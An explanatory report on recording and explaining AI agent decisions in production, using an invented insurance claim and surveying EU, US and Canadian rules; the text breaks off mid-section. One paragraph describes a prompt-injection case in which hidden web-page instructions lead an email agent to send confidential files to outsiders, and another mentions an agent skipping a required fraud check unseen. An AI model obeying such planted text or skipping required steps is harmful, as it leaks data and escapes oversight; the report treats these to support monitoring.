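# Explaining and proving how AI agents reach decisions: observability in production, with insurers as the worked case

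## What there is to observe when an AI agent decides

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It chooses a step, calls a software tool to carry it out, and acts on the result. Unlike a plain chatbot, which produces an answer and stops, an agent can look up a customer's policy, check a repair price, send a payment and write the accompanying letter. Companies now let agents make decisions that affect people, and those people, a supervisor or a court may later ask how a particular decision was made. Answering them depends on observability, the ability to work out from recorded data what a running system did and what state it was in.

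Insurers are a useful case because they answer both to public supervisors and to policyholders who want to know why they were paid less than they claimed. This report considers insurers as users of AI agents, not as sellers of insurance against AI risks.

### An invented motor claim

Suppose a European motor insurer runs an agent that handles 10,000 claims a month. The insurer, the claim and all the figures are invented. A customer claims €1,850. The agent pays €1,400 and refuses the other €450, the cost of a hire car, in a letter that cites a clause of the policy. The agent's retrieval system, the search component that finds documents for the model, had supplied an outdated wording of that clause. The current wording covers the hire car.

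The search returned a document, the payment went through and the letter went out with a proper citation, but the customer is still €450 short. Because nothing crashed, an engineer watching for server errors would have had no reason to investigate.

### The agent loop

The language model at the centre of an agent takes in text and produces more text. Ordinary software around it does the rest. On the invented claim, a run could go like this:

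1. **Instructions.** The software assembles the opening text: standing instructions from the insurer, descriptions of the tools that the model may use, and the claim itself.
2. **Model call.** The software sends that text to the model, often on a supplier's servers. The model's reply may be a request for a tool, in a fixed format that the software can read, such as a search for the policy terms on hire cars.
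3. **Retrieval.** The search tool ranks passages from the insurer's documents by how closely they match the request and returns the best few. Two versions of one clause can be almost identical in wording, so they can score almost the same. Unless the software also filters by date or version, nothing in the ranking favours the current one.
4. **Tool call.** The software runs whatever other tools the model requests, for instance a query to the policy database, and adds each result to the text.
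5. **Memory.** The model retains nothing from one call to the next. The software sends it the accumulated text again each time, sometimes in shortened form, and some agents also store notes for later runs.
6. **Action.** The cycle repeats until the model requests something with an effect outside the system, here a payment and a letter. The software may carry it out directly or hold it for a person to approve.

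If c₁ is the opening text, a₁ the model's first output and o₁ the result that the tool returns, then the text for the next call is c₂ = c₁ + a₁ + o₁, where + means "joined to". The text for every later call is built the same way, so each step depends on the earlier ones. If o₁ is the superseded policy wording, it stays in c₂, c₃ and every later text unless the software cuts it out.

In guidance on its security blog, Microsoft calls this kind of input "assembled context" and contrasts it with the input of a conventional service, which has a bounded form that its designers fixed in advance. The difference matters to anyone who has to account for a decision. The customer's claim form would have been identical under either version of the policy. The fault was in the material that the software placed beside the form, so an insurer that had stored only the form and the final letter could not find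 it.

### Why the same claim can take different paths

An agent given the same insurance claim twice often runs differently each time, for more than one kind of reason.

One source of variation is deliberate randomness. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Developers can set the software to always pick the most likely token, which removes most of the variation but not always all of it. Computers round when they add long series of numbers, so the result can change slightly with the order of the additions, which can depend on how busy the server is. When two tokens are almost equally likely, that small difference can change which one is picked.

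The context assembled for the same claim can also change when someone adds a document to the search index, a database returns a newer price, or the agent's stored notes grow. The supplier may update the model as well.

Small differences also accumulate, because each output feeds the next step. If, for illustration, each step in a ten-step run has a 99% chance of going the usual way, independently of the others, then all ten do so in about 90% of runs (0.99¹⁰). Across the invented insurer's 10,000 monthly claims, roughly 960 runs would leave the usual path at some step. Many of those would still end in the same payment, but the insurer would have to inspect the runs to know which.

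The model probably didn't refuse the customer's hire car by chance, though. Given the superseded wording, it might well refuse the €450 every time. If an insurer ran the claim five times and got five refusals, that would show that the result is stable, but not that it is correct.

### Logs, metrics, traces and spans

The word "observability" comes from control theory, where the engineer Rudolf Kálmán used it around 1960 to describe whether a system's internal state can be inferred from its outputs. Software engineers now use it for a practical version of the same problem. They work from telemetry, the data that a running system sends out about itself, which comes in a few standard forms.

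A log is a series of dated entries, each about one event. For AI systems, Microsoft recommends that the entries include who made the request, the prompts and the model's responses, the tools the agent called and the data sources it consulted. A metric is a number that engineers follow over time, such as response time or error rate. For agents, they also track tokens used, turns taken and the volume of documents retrieved.

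A trace is the linked record of everything that happened in one run of an agent. It consists of spans, and a span is one timed step, such as a model call or a tool call, with its start, its end and whatever details the developers chose to attach. The trace of the invented claim would contain a span for the policy search, a span for each model call and a span for the payment, all under one identifier so that an investigator can put them back in order. (Standard formats for this exist, and a later section takes them up.)

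These forms would reveal quite different things about the refused hire car. The metrics would look normal. The log entry for the letter would lead an investigator to a genuine clause. Only the search span could lead to the superseded document, and only if the developers had it store which version the search returned. A span that recorded only "search completed, 0.4 seconds" (another invented figure) would be useless here.

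Microsoft describes a case with the same structure that involves an attacker. One agent handles email and leaves web searches to a second agent. An attacker has hidden instructions in a page that the second agent opens. The second agent returns the page's text as if it were trustworthy, and the email agent follows the instructions and sends confidential files to outsiders. No component fails, so the health metrics "stay green". Microsoft advises recording, for every run, which pieces of input the software assembled, where each came from and what trust level the system assigned it. It also advises keeping one identifier across a whole conversation, because some failures build up over many turns that each look harmless. An insurance claim that stays open for weeks while the customer sends in photographs and receipts needs a single identifier for the same reason.

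Microsoft sells tools for this work, so it has a commercial interest in arguing that observability should be a condition of release. But the argument from the example holds whichever tools a company buys, because the assembled context cannot be reconstructed with confidence afterwards unless someone stored it.

Microsoft also extends the term "observability" to cover evaluation, which scores the quality of responses and the correct use of tools, and governance, which enforces rules based on the evidence. Companies need both, but grouping them with logs and traces under one term makes it easy to believe that good records are enough to explain or justify a company's decisions.

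### Recording, explaining, proving and justifying

People who ask an insurer to "show how the decision was reached" may want any of four things, each of which requires different evidence.

A trace **records what happened**. For the invented claim, a good trace would hold the search request, the passage returned, the model's outputs, the payment of €1,400 and the text of the letter. The insurer could store all of this without anyone understanding the refusal.

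**Explaining why it happened** requires a claim about causes, such as whether the agent would still have paid the €450 if the search had returned the current wording. The trace strongly suggests that the old wording was the cause, but the model also had the claim form, its instructions and everything else in the context, any of which might have affected the result. To find out, someone has to change the wording, keep everything else fixed and see what the agent does. The citation in the letter doesn't settle the question, because the model produced it as part of its output, and a model's stated reasons may not reflect what caused that output.

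In *Generative AI EU Market Survey* (2026), Alastair Mitton and Kristin Smith of the law firm RPC, writing about European insurers, recommend logging prompts. Logging creates an audit trail, and they say it also helps with explainability, because even someone who cannot see inside the model can compare its input with its output. Such a comparison can expose a refusal that does not fit the documents, or two similar claims with different outcomes. It does not establish which part of the input made the difference, and in the invented case it would not expose a problem, because the refusal fits the document the model received.

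**Proving that the record is true** requires evidence about the record rather than the agent. Suppose the customer complains, and the insurer produces a trace in which the search returned the old wording. The customer's lawyer can reasonably ask whether that entry was written on the day of the decision or in the week after the complaint. A tamper-evident record, in which later changes can be detected, would help the insurer answer, but it does not protect against software that recorded the wrong thing in the first place.

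**Showing that the decision was right** requires a standard from outside the system, in this case the policy wording in force. A claims handler with the correct document could see that the hire car is covered, and would not need a trace or any knowledge of language models. A faulty search can still lead to a correct decision. If the old wording had also covered hire cars, the agent would have correctly paid the full €1,850 after reading an outdated document, and the fault in the search would have gone unnoticed until it damaged another claim.

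So an insurer could have a complete, authentic record of the invented decision and a well-tested explanation of it, and still owe the customer €450.

### How far insurers use generative AI and agents

The broadest evidence on Europe is the *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026) by the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), the EU body that works alongside national insurance supervisors. It received responses from 347 insurance undertakings in 25 countries. The respondents account for an estimated 80% of gross written premiums in the EU, according to *EIOPA Survey on Generative AI Shows Swift But Cautious Adoption* (2026), a summary by the consultancy iason. The survey covers generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images or other content, and agents are a small part of it.

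About 65% of the insurers already used generative AI, and a further 23% planned to within three years. Most insurers were still at the proof-of-concept stage, however. About 64% of the reported uses were internal, such as extracting data from invoices and medical reports or assisting underwriters, and 36% were customer-facing. Andres Lehtmets notes in a newsletter on insurance distribution that three-quarters of the customer-facing applications were still proofs of concept.

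*EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026), a digest by the law firm DLA Piper, reports that 84 of the 957 uses insurers described were agentic, or about 9%, and most of those were at an early stage. Insurers placed 49 in customer-facing work and 35 in the back office. The examples already in production did modest work, giving information about claims through chatbots and summarising customers' calls. Insurers expected agents to spread through claims, underwriting and fraud detection over three to five years, and named explainability and traceability among the difficulties. The invented insurer, whose agent pays and refuses claims itself, is therefore well ahead of the typical respondent.

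According to the same digest, 38% of insurers use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a company's own documents and passes the results to the model. The invented claim went wrong in this process.

In the announcement accompanying the report, EIOPA (2026) described "strong human oversight", and Mitton and Smith found that keeping a "human in the loop" remained a core principle, with limited appetite for letting agents act on their own. Of the insurers, 49% had a dedicated AI policy, up from a quarter in 2023. These are insurers' accounts of their own practice, and having a reviewer does not show what the reviewer gets to see. On the invented claim, a person who checked the letter against the clause the agent had retrieved would have found a perfect match and approved the letter.

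The survey is also older than its publication date suggests, since EIOPA (2025) launched it on 15 May 2025. Newer figures point to wider use, though none of them measures quite the same thing:

| Source | Whom it covers | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| DLA Piper, on EIOPA's survey | 347 European insurers | 84 of 957 generative AI uses were agentic |
| UK survey, November 2026 | about 100 regulated financial firms | 80% had deployed agents; 2% gave them high autonomy |
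| Moody's, October 2026 | North American insurers and brokers | two-thirds had AI of some kind in production across core operations |
| Sapiens, October 2026 | insurers | 87% prioritised agentic AI; 16% had adopted it |

The UK figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey the Bank ran with the Financial Conduct Authority. The Financial Times reported them, as did outlets drawing on its coverage, including 凤凰网财经 in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). The 80% is the share of firms with any agent at all, whereas the 9% in EIOPA's survey is a share of uses, so the difference between them does not measure growth. The Moody's result, which Recamara reported in *AI now mainstream at North American insurers* (2026), does not separate agents from older kinds of AI. Sapiens sells software to insurers and has a commercial interest in the gap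 between ambition and adoption that Beinsure's *Sapiens Insurance AI Maturity Index* (2026) relays. Still, the 2% in the UK survey is consistent with what European insurers reported a year earlier, which is that firms install agents much more readily than they let them act alone.

Third parties provided 53% of the AI systems that the UK firms considered most important. Only 24% of firms claimed a deep understanding of those third-party systems, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances about safety, as 凤凰网财经 reported. EIOPA's respondents also relied heavily on outside providers. An insurer that uses a supplier's model can record what it sent and what came back, but it cannot see what happened on the supplier's servers in between. In the hire car case, that would matter less if the insurer had kept the text it sent, because the superseded wording was already in it.

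## Settling what the record must show, and to whom

An insurer can't sensibly decide which parts of an agent's run to store until it knows which questions it may have to answer later. Some of those questions come from binding law and others from supervisors' published guidance. Few of these texts mention agents. Most describe a result, such as traceability or orderly records, and leave the choice of data to the company.

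### From a duty to a question

The duties are easiest to turn into questions one at a time. Under the EU's AI Act, for instance, a company that uses a high-risk AI system must monitor it on the basis of its instructions for use. An official checking compliance would want to know what the instructions allowed and whether the agent kept to them. In the invented motor claim, the official could ask the insurer whether the agent was allowed to refuse a hire car without a person's approval. To answer, the insurer needs the limits it had set for the agent, the date they took effect, and the part of the trace that shows whether anyone approved the letter.

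It also helps to write down who might ask about a decision. The customer cares about one claim. A supervisor is more likely to ask how many other customers received a refusal based on the old wording, and the invented insurer, with 10,000 claims a month, would struggle to answer if it could only open traces one by one. A judge may ask about the customer's claim three years later, after the supplier has withdrawn the model. The data therefore has to be searchable by document as well as by claim, and to outlast the software that produced it.

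The legal force of a requirement also matters. An authority can penalise a breach of a regulation, while an insurer that departs from guidance usually has to explain to its supervisor how else it complies with the underlying law.

### Logging and monitoring under the AI Act

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it binds companies in every member state directly. Its record-keeping duties apply to high-risk systems and are divided between the provider and the deployer. The provider develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it into service under its own name, while the deployer uses it. These definitions appear in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law. An insurer that rents a language model but builds the agent around it, for its own use and under its own name, is probably both provider and deployer.

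According to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically over its lifetime. The recorded events must help people spot situations in which the system presents a risk or has changed substantially, and must support monitoring by both provider and deployer. Article 12 lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces against a database. Those logs must cover the start and end of each use, the reference database the system checked, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

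Insurance has no such list. If lawmakers wrote a similar one, the "reference database" for the invented claim would be the insurer's collection of policy wordings, and the log would also have to identify which version was used.

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs for a time that suits the system's purpose and for at least six months, according to the copy hosted by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the same minimum for deployers, but only for logs under their control, which leaves out whatever happens on a model supplier's servers. Other EU or national law can change the period, and financial institutions must keep the logs as part of the documentation that financial services law already requires.

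Article 26 also requires deployers to monitor the system in operation. If they have reason to think it presents a risk, they must tell the provider and the authorities and stop using it. Financial institutions satisfy the basic monitoring duty by complying with the internal governance rules in financial services law, so an insurer would look to insurance law for much of the detail, even for a high-risk system.

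Providers have a separate duty to carry out post-market monitoring, which means collecting and analysing data on how a system performs throughout its life. They must have a written plan for this, according to the European Commission's *Article 72* page, and the Commission must publish guidance and a template by 2 September 2027. Financial institutions that provide high-risk systems for credit scoring or insurance may build the plan into their existing monitoring arrangements.

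None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that amends the AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) explains that the regulation moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, the category that includes insurance, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products start on 2 August 2028. The template for post-market monitoring is therefore due only three months before insurers would need it.

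Systems already on the market before December 2027 come under the requirements only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The Act defines a substantial modification as an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Developers often change agents by swapping the model, adding a tool or rewriting the instructions. An insurer relying on this exemption therefore needs a dated history of changes to show that none was a substantial modification.

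### Whether a motor claims agent is high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses. Point 5(c) covers risk assessment and pricing for natural persons in life and health insurance. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI* (2026) interpret risk assessment as evaluating a person's risk profile to decide whether to offer, deny, revoke or deliver cover, or on what terms. Pricing means the methods and criteria for setting premiums.

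The invented agent falls outside that definition for two independent reasons. It handles motor insurance, which the draft guidelines expressly exclude, and it settles claims. The Commission places claims management outside point 5(c) even in health insurance, and its *Essential Services* page repeats the example. The Commission reasons that checking whether a claim is valid, or how much to pay, differs from assessing or pricing a risk, although the outcome may affect how much a person benefits from the policy.

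That reading fits the wording of the list better than it reflects the possible harm, since a refused claim for an operation could cost someone far more than a higher premium. The Actuarial Association of Europe (2025) had asked the Commission to explicitly cover some uses beyond life and health, including compulsory motor liability insurance, which the draft leaves out.

Small changes to the product could still bring a motor insurer into scope. The draft treats accident insurance as health insurance for this purpose, and many motor insurers sell accident cover for the driver alongside the main policy. A system that priced such cover for individuals might well be high-risk. Doing other work as well would not exempt it, because a system need not serve the listed purpose exclusively. Point 5(c) has no exception for fraud detection, although a fraud tool that is a distinct system stays out of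 scope.

An insurer should record this reasoning as well as its conclusion, because the classification could change. The guidelines are still a draft, and the European Commission states in the general principles part of *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) that they are not binding and that only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. A supervisor could check the insurer's judgement later if the insurer kept a dated note of what the agent does, which lines of business it serves and why the insurer judged it not to be high-risk.

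Some parts of the Act apply to the motor agent anyway. Lewis Silkin notes that since 2 August 2026 people have had to be told when they are interacting with an AI system. This matters if the agent chats with customers. Companies must also take measures to support AI literacy among staff. The useful records are a copy of the notice customers saw, with its dates, and details of the training that claims handlers received.

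### European insurance law and EIOPA's opinion

For systems outside the high-risk list, the main European text is EIOPA's *Opinion on Artificial Intelligence governance and risk management*, published on 6 August 2025. This guidance for national supervisors clarifies how existing insurance law applies to AI. William Fry, an Irish law firm, points out that it adds no requirements and does not extend the AI Act's high-risk rules to every system an insurer uses.

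DLA Piper (2025) names Solvency II, the Insurance Distribution Directive and the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) as the underlying binding law. Solvency II governs insurers' capital and internal organisation, and its detailed rules require adequate and orderly records of the business. The distribution directive governs how insurers sell policies and treat customers. DORA covers the reliability and security of financial firms' computer systems, and its technical rules require insurers to decide which events to log, how long to keep the logs and how to protect them from tampering. These duties apply to the computer systems behind a motor claims agent whether or not the AI Act does.

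EIOPA's opinion sets expectations for areas including data governance, documentation and record-keeping, explainability and human oversight. An insurer's records of data and modelling methods should allow it to reproduce and trace results. Burning Cost (2026), a blog on insurance pricing, calls the documentation template in the opinion's first annex the closest any regulator has come to publishing a worked example for AI in non-life pricing.

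A template for documenting a model is a good start for documenting an agent, but it wouldn't be enough for the hire car decision. The insurer could fill in every part accurately, describing the language model, the search tool and the tests, and still have no record of which clause the search returned on the day of the decision. The template centres on how the insurer built and tested the system, but the opinion's aim of traceability supports keeping that data for each run too.

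How much an insurer should keep depends on proportionality. In its note on the opinion, the Actuarial Association of Europe (2025) distinguishes the nature and scale of the insurer's operations from the possible effect on policyholders. Both call for a fuller record in the case of the invented agent, since it handles thousands of claims and can refuse payment without a person's involvement. An agent that only summarises phone calls would justify a thinner record. EIOPA may also add to the opinion. When publishing it, EIOPA (2025) said it planned to analyse specific AI systems further and issue guidance where appropriate.

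### The United States and Canada

U.S. states regulate insurance and coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). In December 2023 the NAIC adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI. The bulletin takes effect in a state only when that state's insurance department issues it. By late 2025 about half of the states had done so, some with changes.

The bulletin is guidance on existing law, including the state laws against unfair trade practices and unfair claims settlement. Under this guidance, insurers should have a written programme for governing AI that covers the whole life of a policy, including claims. A state insurance department may ask for the programme, evidence that the insurer followed it, and records on a particular system, such as where its data comes from, how current the data is, and how the system was validated and checked for drift. Where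 appropriate, contracts with suppliers should give the insurer audit rights and require the supplier to cooperate with regulators' inquiries. A later section on evidence for supervisors covers the NAIC's newer supplement for examiners.

"Currency" is the helpful word for the invented claim. An insurer would have a gap in its evidence if it checked whether its data was up to date when it launched the agent, but did not check a year later whether the search index still held superseded wordings.

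Older claims rules can require more than the AI guidance does. California's fair claims settlement regulations are binding and require claim files detailed enough to reconstruct the relevant events and their dates. Insurers must keep the files for the current year and the previous four. The regulations don't mention AI, but if an agent's search determined the outcome of a claim, it is hard to see how a file without that search could comply.

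Colorado has binding rules specifically for algorithms. A 2021 statute prohibits unfair discrimination through external consumer data, such as credit histories or purchasing habits, and through models that use such data. The state's governance regulation first applied to life insurers and has covered private motor and health insurers since October 2025. Insurers must keep a version-controlled inventory of the external data and models they use, and document changes, testing and monitoring. The statute counts claims management as an insurance practice. An agent that reads only the claim, the policy and a repair price would probably fall outside these rules, but one that also used a credit-based score to decide which claims to question could fall within them.

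Canada takes a broader approach. The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, which supervises federally regulated banks and insurers, published its final guideline on model risk, E-23, in September 2025. It takes effect on 1 May 2027 and covers AI as well as conventional models. It sets supervisory expectations, not law, but the office can act against institutions that manage their risks badly. Under the guideline, insurers should keep an inventory of their models, with details such as version, owner, uses and limitations, and should document each model from design through review, deployment and monitoring to retirement. The office supervises insurers' soundness, while the provinces regulate how insurers treat customers. An insurer could therefore follow E-23 closely and still lack the evidence to settle one customer's complaint.

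### Standards for logging

One might expect technical standards to fill in the missing detail. They matter particularly under the AI Act because authorities presume that a high-risk system meets a requirement if it conforms to the corresponding harmonised standard. A harmonised standard is one that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request and that is listed in the EU's Official Journal.

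The bodies writing these standards missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to Tristan Marcelin's timeline for European Parliament Research, *AI Act* (2025, with later updates). By 21 October 2026, the date of the latest update, they had published one standard, on quality management for AI providers, and were still developing the rest. Two drafts concern logging. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on AI system logging that European bodies are also preparing for use in the EU, and the European draft prEN 18229-1 covers logging, transparency and human oversight. Until a logging standard has harmonised status, an insurer can borrow ideas from the drafts but gains no presumption of compliance by following them.

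### How long to keep the record

The AI Act's six-month minimum is a poor guide to how long to keep claims records, even where it applies. Suppose the letter refusing the hire car went out on 10 March 2026 and German law governs the policy. The six months would end on 10 September 2026. But under the ordinary German limitation period, a customer has three years to sue, usually counted from the end of the year in which the claim arose and the customer knew of it. That period would end on 31 December 2029, almost 46 months after the letter, and negotiations can extend it. In France and Italy, the period for claims under an insurance contract is generally two years.

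The insurer can't keep everything forever, because EU data protection law forbids keeping personal data for longer than its purpose requires. A sensible rule is to keep the data about a decision until the customer can no longer sue and any open dispute has ended, then delete it unless another law requires keeping it longer.

Material shared across decisions needs a different retention rule. The old policy wording, the agent's instructions and the list of model versions each help explain thousands of decisions, so the insurer needs to keep them until the last of those decisions can no longer be disputed. If it routinely deletes policy wordings two years after replacing them, it could destroy the document that explains a live claim.

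IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, observes that most mid-market companies have retention policies, but often can't prove that the policies cover the AI system in question or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs. It also says that an organisation chart proves little about human oversight without a named reviewer, the reviewer's authority and a record of what happened. An insurer could test both its retention and its oversight by picking a two-year-old claim at random and asking staff to produce its trace, including what the reviewer saw.

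### Whether the law requires full traces

None of these texts explicitly requires a full trace of an agent's run, so a compliance officer could fairly object to keeping one. For a motor claims agent in Europe, the AI Act's logging duties probably don't apply, and the other texts contain general duties and guidance. Traces also cost money to store, and they contain personal data that the insurer must protect.

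*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML 2026, takes the opposite view for high-risk systems. It argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions are "conformance-insufficient" where people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody really exercised. This goes further than Article 12, which requires only traceability appropriate to the system's purpose, so the argument is more convincing as a warning about what ordinary logs miss than as an interpretation of the law. A log could show that a claims handler clicked "approve" on the invented letter but not that the handler had seen only the outdated clause.

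The better reason to keep more is practical. A conventional pricing model calculates a premium from a fixed set of inputs, so an insurer can usually recalculate the premium if it keeps those inputs and the exact model version. An agent's input is the whole assembled context, including retrieved passages and tool results, so an insurer that discards these will struggle to meet any general duty to keep traceable or reproducible records.

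The necessary record can still be much smaller than "everything". Because the context accumulates, the text sent to the model in the last call before the refusal usually contains most of what came earlier. The insurer could keep that text, the model's reply, the versions of the documents and software, the final actions and any human review. Where the software had shortened the text, the insurer would also need the earlier material. It could delete server timings and duplicate text much sooner.

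The table applies this to the invented claim. "Claim period" means the time until the customer can no longer sue and any open dispute has ended. These periods are one possible schedule, and national law may require longer ones.

| Question | Who asks it | Data that answers it | How long to keep it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the customer claim, and what did the insurer pay and refuse? | Customer, ombudsman, court | Claim form, receipts, payment record, letter | Claim period, or longer under accounting law |
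| Which policy wording was in force? | Customer, ombudsman, court | Dated policy versions and the customer's own policy documents | Until the last claim under that wording is beyond dispute |
| Which wording did the agent receive? | Complaints handler, court | Search request, passage returned, document version | Claim period |
| Would the current wording have changed the result? | Complaints handler, court | Full text sent to the model, its reply, model version and settings | Claim period |
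| Was the agent allowed to refuse the hire car by itself? | Supervisor, internal auditor | Approved limits on the agent, with dates | Until the last decision under those limits is beyond dispute |
| Did a person review the refusal, and what did they see? | Customer, supervisor | Reviewer's name and authority, time, material shown, decision | Claim period |
| How many other claims relied on the old wording? | Supervisor, internal auditor | Search records that staff can filter by document version | Claim period of each affected claim |
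| When did the insurer notice, and what did it do? | Supervisor | Alerts, complaints, corrections and repayments | Until the last affected claim is beyond dispute |
| Why did the insurer treat the agent as not high-risk? | Supervisor | Dated classification note and history of changes | While the agent is in use, then until its last decision is beyond dispute |

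## Tying each decision to the system's design documents

The system's design documents should state the limits on what the invented claims agent may do without approval, such as refusing a hire car. Design-level transparency means what a company discloses about a system before it runs, such as its purpose, components, data, tests and limits.

### What the documents contain

A model card describes one trained model's intended use, testing, performance and limitations. A data card describes a dataset, including where the data came from and how it was collected. A system card covers a whole product built around a model, including its risks and the measures against them. *Knowledge Cards* (2026) dates model cards and IBM's similar FactSheets to 2019 and data cards to 2022.

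The claims agent needs documents from both the model's supplier and the insurer. The supplier can describe the language model, but only the insurer can document that the agent settles motor claims, searches a collection of policy wordings and sends payments. Annex IV of the AI Act lists the contents of the technical documentation for high-risk systems, including the system's architecture, data, test reports and changes over its life. A motor claims agent is probably not high-risk, but the insurer can still use the list as a template.

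Some companies also keep an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a system's components. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) examined about 97,500 software-generated lists for models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The lists were structurally valid but only moderately complete, and they often omitted the model's intended use and technical limitations.

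A paragraph of prose cannot state the limits on an agent's actions precisely enough. *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes a versioned file of rules that software can read. Each rule names an actor, an action, the thing acted on, a condition and an effect, which is to allow the action, deny it or pass it to a person. For the invented insurer, one rule could require the claims agent to pass any refusal of a claim item above €500 to a person. The file also states the dates between which it is valid, and any exception needs a named approver and an expiry date.

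This is one author's proposal, with example cards for finance, healthcare and defence. Mavračić wants the card to guide both the agent and its auditors. Putting the rules in the model's instructions makes it more likely to follow them, but the software that sends the payments should also check the limits.

### Choosing a model that people can read

Sometimes the insurer can avoid much of the problem by using something simpler than a language model. For hire cars, it could use a rule to pay if the customer's policy covers them, the damaged car was in for repair, and the hire lasted no more than 14 days (an invented limit). Anyone can read that rule and see why a claim failed.

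The language model could still read the receipts and extract the dates, and the rule would make the decision. Any mistake by the model would then be a wrong fact, such as a misread date, which a claims handler could check against the receipt. But someone has to translate every clause into a rule and keep the rule up to date, and words like "reasonable" are hard to turn into rules. A rule based on the superseded wording would also have refused the €450, but the insurer could have found every affected customer by searching for that version of the rule.

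Nobody can read a large language model in this way, even with full documentation. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 95 publications, explains that training turns the data into numerical parameters that do not link back to their sources. Major developers also keep their training data secret. If the supplier published a data card, it could show the insurer what kinds of text went into the model, but it could not connect the refusal to any particular text.

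### How much developers disclose

Developers publish little documentation for their agents. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for 45 pieces of information on each of 30 prominent agents for *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. They found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries on safety, evaluation and social impact. Only four agents had their own system card, and developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the 30. Business platforms, which an insurer might well buy, had the largest share of empty safety entries among the three kinds of agent in the index, at 66%.

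The index used public information up to the end of 2025, so a business customer may get more information under contract. But some of the gap comes from how companies build agents. Staufer and colleagues describe HubSpot's Breeze, a platform on which businesses configure their own agents. HubSpot can't anticipate every use, and the business can't inspect the underlying model. An insurer using such a platform has to test and document its own agent, because no supplier has seen the finished product.

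Further up the supply chain, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of large general-purpose models on 100 points of disclosure. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the two averages aren't really comparable, because 55 of the 100 points were new, only nine stayed the same, and some had become stricter. Some companies did withdraw information they had published before. The range of scores is more informative. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14, so secrecy is at least partly a choice.

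Two of the detailed results matter to anyone documenting an agent. All 13 companies published a change log, but six, including Amazon, Meta and Mistral, disclosed no protocol for versioning and retiring models. Twelve companies published tests of their models' abilities, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts outsiders would need to repeat them.

Research papers have a similar imbalance. *AGENT-O* (2026) scored 279 papers on healthcare agents and found incomplete reporting of evaluation in about 26% of them, of the running system and its architecture in about 85%, and of provenance and reproducibility in 78%.

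Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) assessed what 13 providers publish about their models' effects after release and found uneven progress. It also noted that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favour private disclosure. An insurer with a good contract may benefit from this, but its policyholders won't see the documents.

### What a test report can say about one decision

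Even complete documents describe only how a system usually behaves. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between usually answering correctly and answering correctly every time. It has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture, in 136 families of four close variants. Each model answered every question six times.

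The usual score, single-try accuracy, is the share of individual answers that are correct. The stricter score is the chance that a model gets all 16 answers right when it answers each of the four questions in a family four times. Suppose a model answers three of the questions correctly all six times, and the fourth five times out of six. Its single-try accuracy is 23/24, or about 96%. There are 15 ways to choose four of the six answers to the fourth question, and only five of them leave out the wrong answer, so the stricter score is 5/15, or 33%.

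The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try and averaged 86% on the strict measure. Across all 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong every time, and half from questions it got right only some of the time. A thorough test report can show the first kind of failure but is much less help with the second, because a model may pass a question during testing and fail it the next day.

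Success on one question also doesn't guarantee success on a similar one. Among the top 12 models, in most question families with any wrong answer, the model gave wrong answers to only one question and got the other three right on every run.

These percentages don't carry over to insurance claims, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had already got wrong and tested single answers without tools. A claims agent might do better or worse. But any average has the same problem, which is that it doesn't show which decisions are wrong. Suppose the invented insurer's report shows that the agent decided 98% of its test claims correctly. That may be a good reason to approve the agent, but at 10,000 claims a month it would still mean about 200 wrong decisions, and the report wouldn't show whether the hire car decision was one of them. If the testers had loaded only the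 current policy wording, they would not have seen this fault.

### Why a trace cannot show what was permitted

The trace has the opposite weakness, because it records what the agent did but not what it was allowed to do. On the invented claim, it shows that the agent refused €450 and that nobody approved the letter. The same trace would record normal operation if the insurer lets the agent refuse items of up to €500, and a breach if the limit is €250.

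Missing steps are even harder to detect. If the insurer requires a fraud check before every payment and the agent skips it, nothing in the trace shows that a step is missing. A reviewer can identify the omission only by comparing the trace with a document that lists the required steps.

In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough in Insurance* (Insurance Thought Leadership), Bhargavi Vepuri warns that a system can be "perfectly observable and still be allowed to do too much". A complete record of an agent's tool calls doesn't show whether the agent should have had those tools. Vepuri recommends both keeping evidence and setting enforceable boundaries, such as transaction limits and approved tools.

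### Linking each run to an approved release

To use the two sources together, the insurer has to know which documents applied to which run. Today's limits may differ from those in force when the refusal went out on 10 March 2026. One workable procedure is:

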